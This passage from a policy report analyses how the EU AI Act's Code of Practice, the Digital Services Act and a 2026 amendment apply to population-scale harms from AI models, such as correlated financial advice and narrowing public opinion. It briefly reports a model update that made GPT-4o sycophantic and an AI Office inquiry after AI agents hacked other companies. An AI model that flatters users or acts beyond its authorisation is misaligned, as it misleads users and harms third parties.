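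It is hard to show that a model caused opinions to converge, because they converge for many reasons, including people learning the same facts. The Act requires only that the harm be reasonably foreseeable, so a provider can't wait for proof that its model is responsible. The provider must still estimate the harm's probability and severity, though nobody has established how much loss of variety in opinion would damage a democracy. Under the Code, the provider can give a qualitative estimate such as "moderate", which makes the task possible but leaves the provider a lot of discretion.

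### What a provider would have to do

If the provider decided that either risk was systemic, the Code would require it to describe how the harm could happen, test the model, estimate the risk and set criteria for accepting it. The provider could release the model or keep it on the market only if the risk met those criteria.

For the four named risks, the criteria must include measurable levels of capability. Capability levels would be of little use for correlated advice, because a model can become more capable without making its users act more alike. For other risks, the Future of Life Institute's text of the Code allows different criteria where capability levels are unsuitable. For example, a provider could require the decisions of investors who use its model to be equivalent to at least 100 independent decisions, which would limit the average correlation between two investors' decisions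 to about 0.01.

If the model failed this test, the provider would have to reduce the risk and repeat the assessment. The Code's examples of safety measures include changing the model's behavior and expanding access gradually. To reduce correlated selling, a provider could have its model suggest different selling thresholds to different clients, as in Kohli's simulation.

The provider must send the AI Office a report on the model, normally by the time of release. It must update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months, with some exceptions. If a deliberate change to a model materially undermines the original case for releasing it, the provider must reassess the risks before the change reaches the public. One of the Code's examples of such a change is further training that materially alters a model's tendencies. An update like the one that made GPT-4o sycophantic might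 therefore require a new assessment today.

Other reporting rules suit individual failures better than population-scale harms. The report must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation. Five samples can show what a typical answer looks like, but not whether a million people received the same one. The AI Office can ask for a larger sample.

A serious incident, under the Act, is one that leads to

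- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of legal duties that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

A market crash might count as harm to property, but a gradual narrowing of opinion probably wouldn't qualify. The Code also requires incident reports to give at least approximate start and end dates and to describe the outputs that led to the harm. A provider would struggle to do either for a harm that built up over years from acceptable replies.

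### The dispute over scope

The drafters of the Code faced criticism from two directions. Hugging Face's *EU AI Act* (2024), the AI model hosting company's December response to the first draft, argued that the list of risks nearly missed the most likely kind of systemic harm, "unintentional" harm from unsuitable commercial uses of AI on an unprecedented scale. Many of its examples were plain failures, such as outages caused by faulty AI-written code. But it also warned that biases in different uses of one model could add up against the same groups, which is close to the concern about algorithmic monoculture.

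Hugging Face also argued that persuasion depends too much on context for anyone to evaluate it by testing a model alone. The same objection applies to most population-scale harms. The company has an interest in the outcome, since many of its users are smaller developers who would find elaborate safety tests expensive.

In March 2025, lawmakers who had negotiated the Act wrote to the Commission to protest that a later draft made it voluntary to assess various risks to democracy and fundamental rights. They argued that the drafters had confused which models the rules cover with which risks providers must assess. A model's capabilities or reach determine whether it is covered, but the provider of a covered model must assess every kind of systemic risk, including risks to society as a whole.

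The chairs who led the Code's drafting defended a narrower reading in a statement that accompanies the Future of Life Institute's copy of the final Code. They consider the link to frontier capabilities the core of the legal definition. They wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers and warned that the compute threshold might soon cover hundreds of models, so they asked the Commission to state that the duties apply only to risks specific to the frontier. According to the Code, the choice of four named risks took account of international approaches. Recital 110 also describes these approaches, but its list includes disinformation and bias, and bias is not among the Code's four risks.

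The lawmakers' reading is hard to reconcile with the Act's definition of systemic risk, which requires the risk, and not just the model, to be specific to high-impact capabilities. But the drafters' reading is hard to reconcile with the Commission's power to designate a model for its impact. If a less advanced model were covered because half of Europe used it, none of its risks would be specific to frontier capabilities, so under that reading its provider might have nothing to assess. The lawmakers' reading probably fits the Act's purpose better, and the European Commission describes systemic risks as coming from the most advanced models or from others with "an equivalent impact".

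The final Code is a compromise that keeps the short list but commits signatories to search for other risks. It is still unsettled whether that search must cover population-scale harms. Only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* acknowledges, though the Commission will base its enforcement on its own guidelines.

### The Digital Services Act

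The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) is better suited to addressing harms to public debate than the AI Act because its obligations depend on a service's reach, not its capability. Its strictest rules apply to online platforms and search engines that the Commission has designated as having at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Each year, these companies must assess their services' foreseeable effects on matters such as civic discourse, elections, fundamental rights and public health. They must also reduce the risks they find, pay for independent audits and publish their assessments, with some redactions. Approved researchers can request data from them.

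Under the DSA, a provider couldn't dismiss homogenization of opinion by arguing that a weaker model would cause it too. The provider would still have to decide whether the effect was foreseeable and harmful. The financial case fits the DSA less well, since economic stability isn't one of the effects it lists.

The DSA covers a chatbot only if it counts as a platform or search engine, or is part of one. AI summaries in Google Search clearly fall within a designated service. A chatbot that searches the web resembles a search engine, but one that answers only from its training is harder to classify. A bank's investment app would normally fall outside these rules, even if it used the same model as a covered service.

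*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, connects that Act to the Digital Services Act (DSA). If an AI system is a very large platform or search engine, or part of one, regulators should start with the assessments and audits that the DSA requires. The AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act afterward. Lawmakers justified this partly by the services' reach and their "potential to cause complex and large societal harms".

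The same regulation made the AI Office the sole supervisor of most AI systems that a company builds on its own models. This could help with population-scale harms, which depend on how a chatbot is used as well as on the model behind it. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the regulation also postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. The regulation didn't change which general-purpose models count as posing systemic risk.

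### Enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose models for breaking these rules. The Commission's first known inquiries concern security failures. In October, Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the AI Office was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic after their AI agents hacked other companies, and that lawyers disagreed about whether the Act applied. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that the Commission was still assessing the companies' replies as of December 6. Formal investigations could begin that month and lead to fines of up to 3% of annual sales. These cases may clarify what the Act covers, but they don't concern the combined effect of individually acceptable outputs.

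The public may not learn whether providers are assessing such effects. Signatories must publish summaries of their model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and can remove commercially sensitive information. CSET criticizes this rule for limiting public scrutiny. Outsiders might be unable to tell whether a provider had studied correlated advice in detail and shared the results only with the AI Office, or had decided that the risk didn't meet the definition and published nothing about it.
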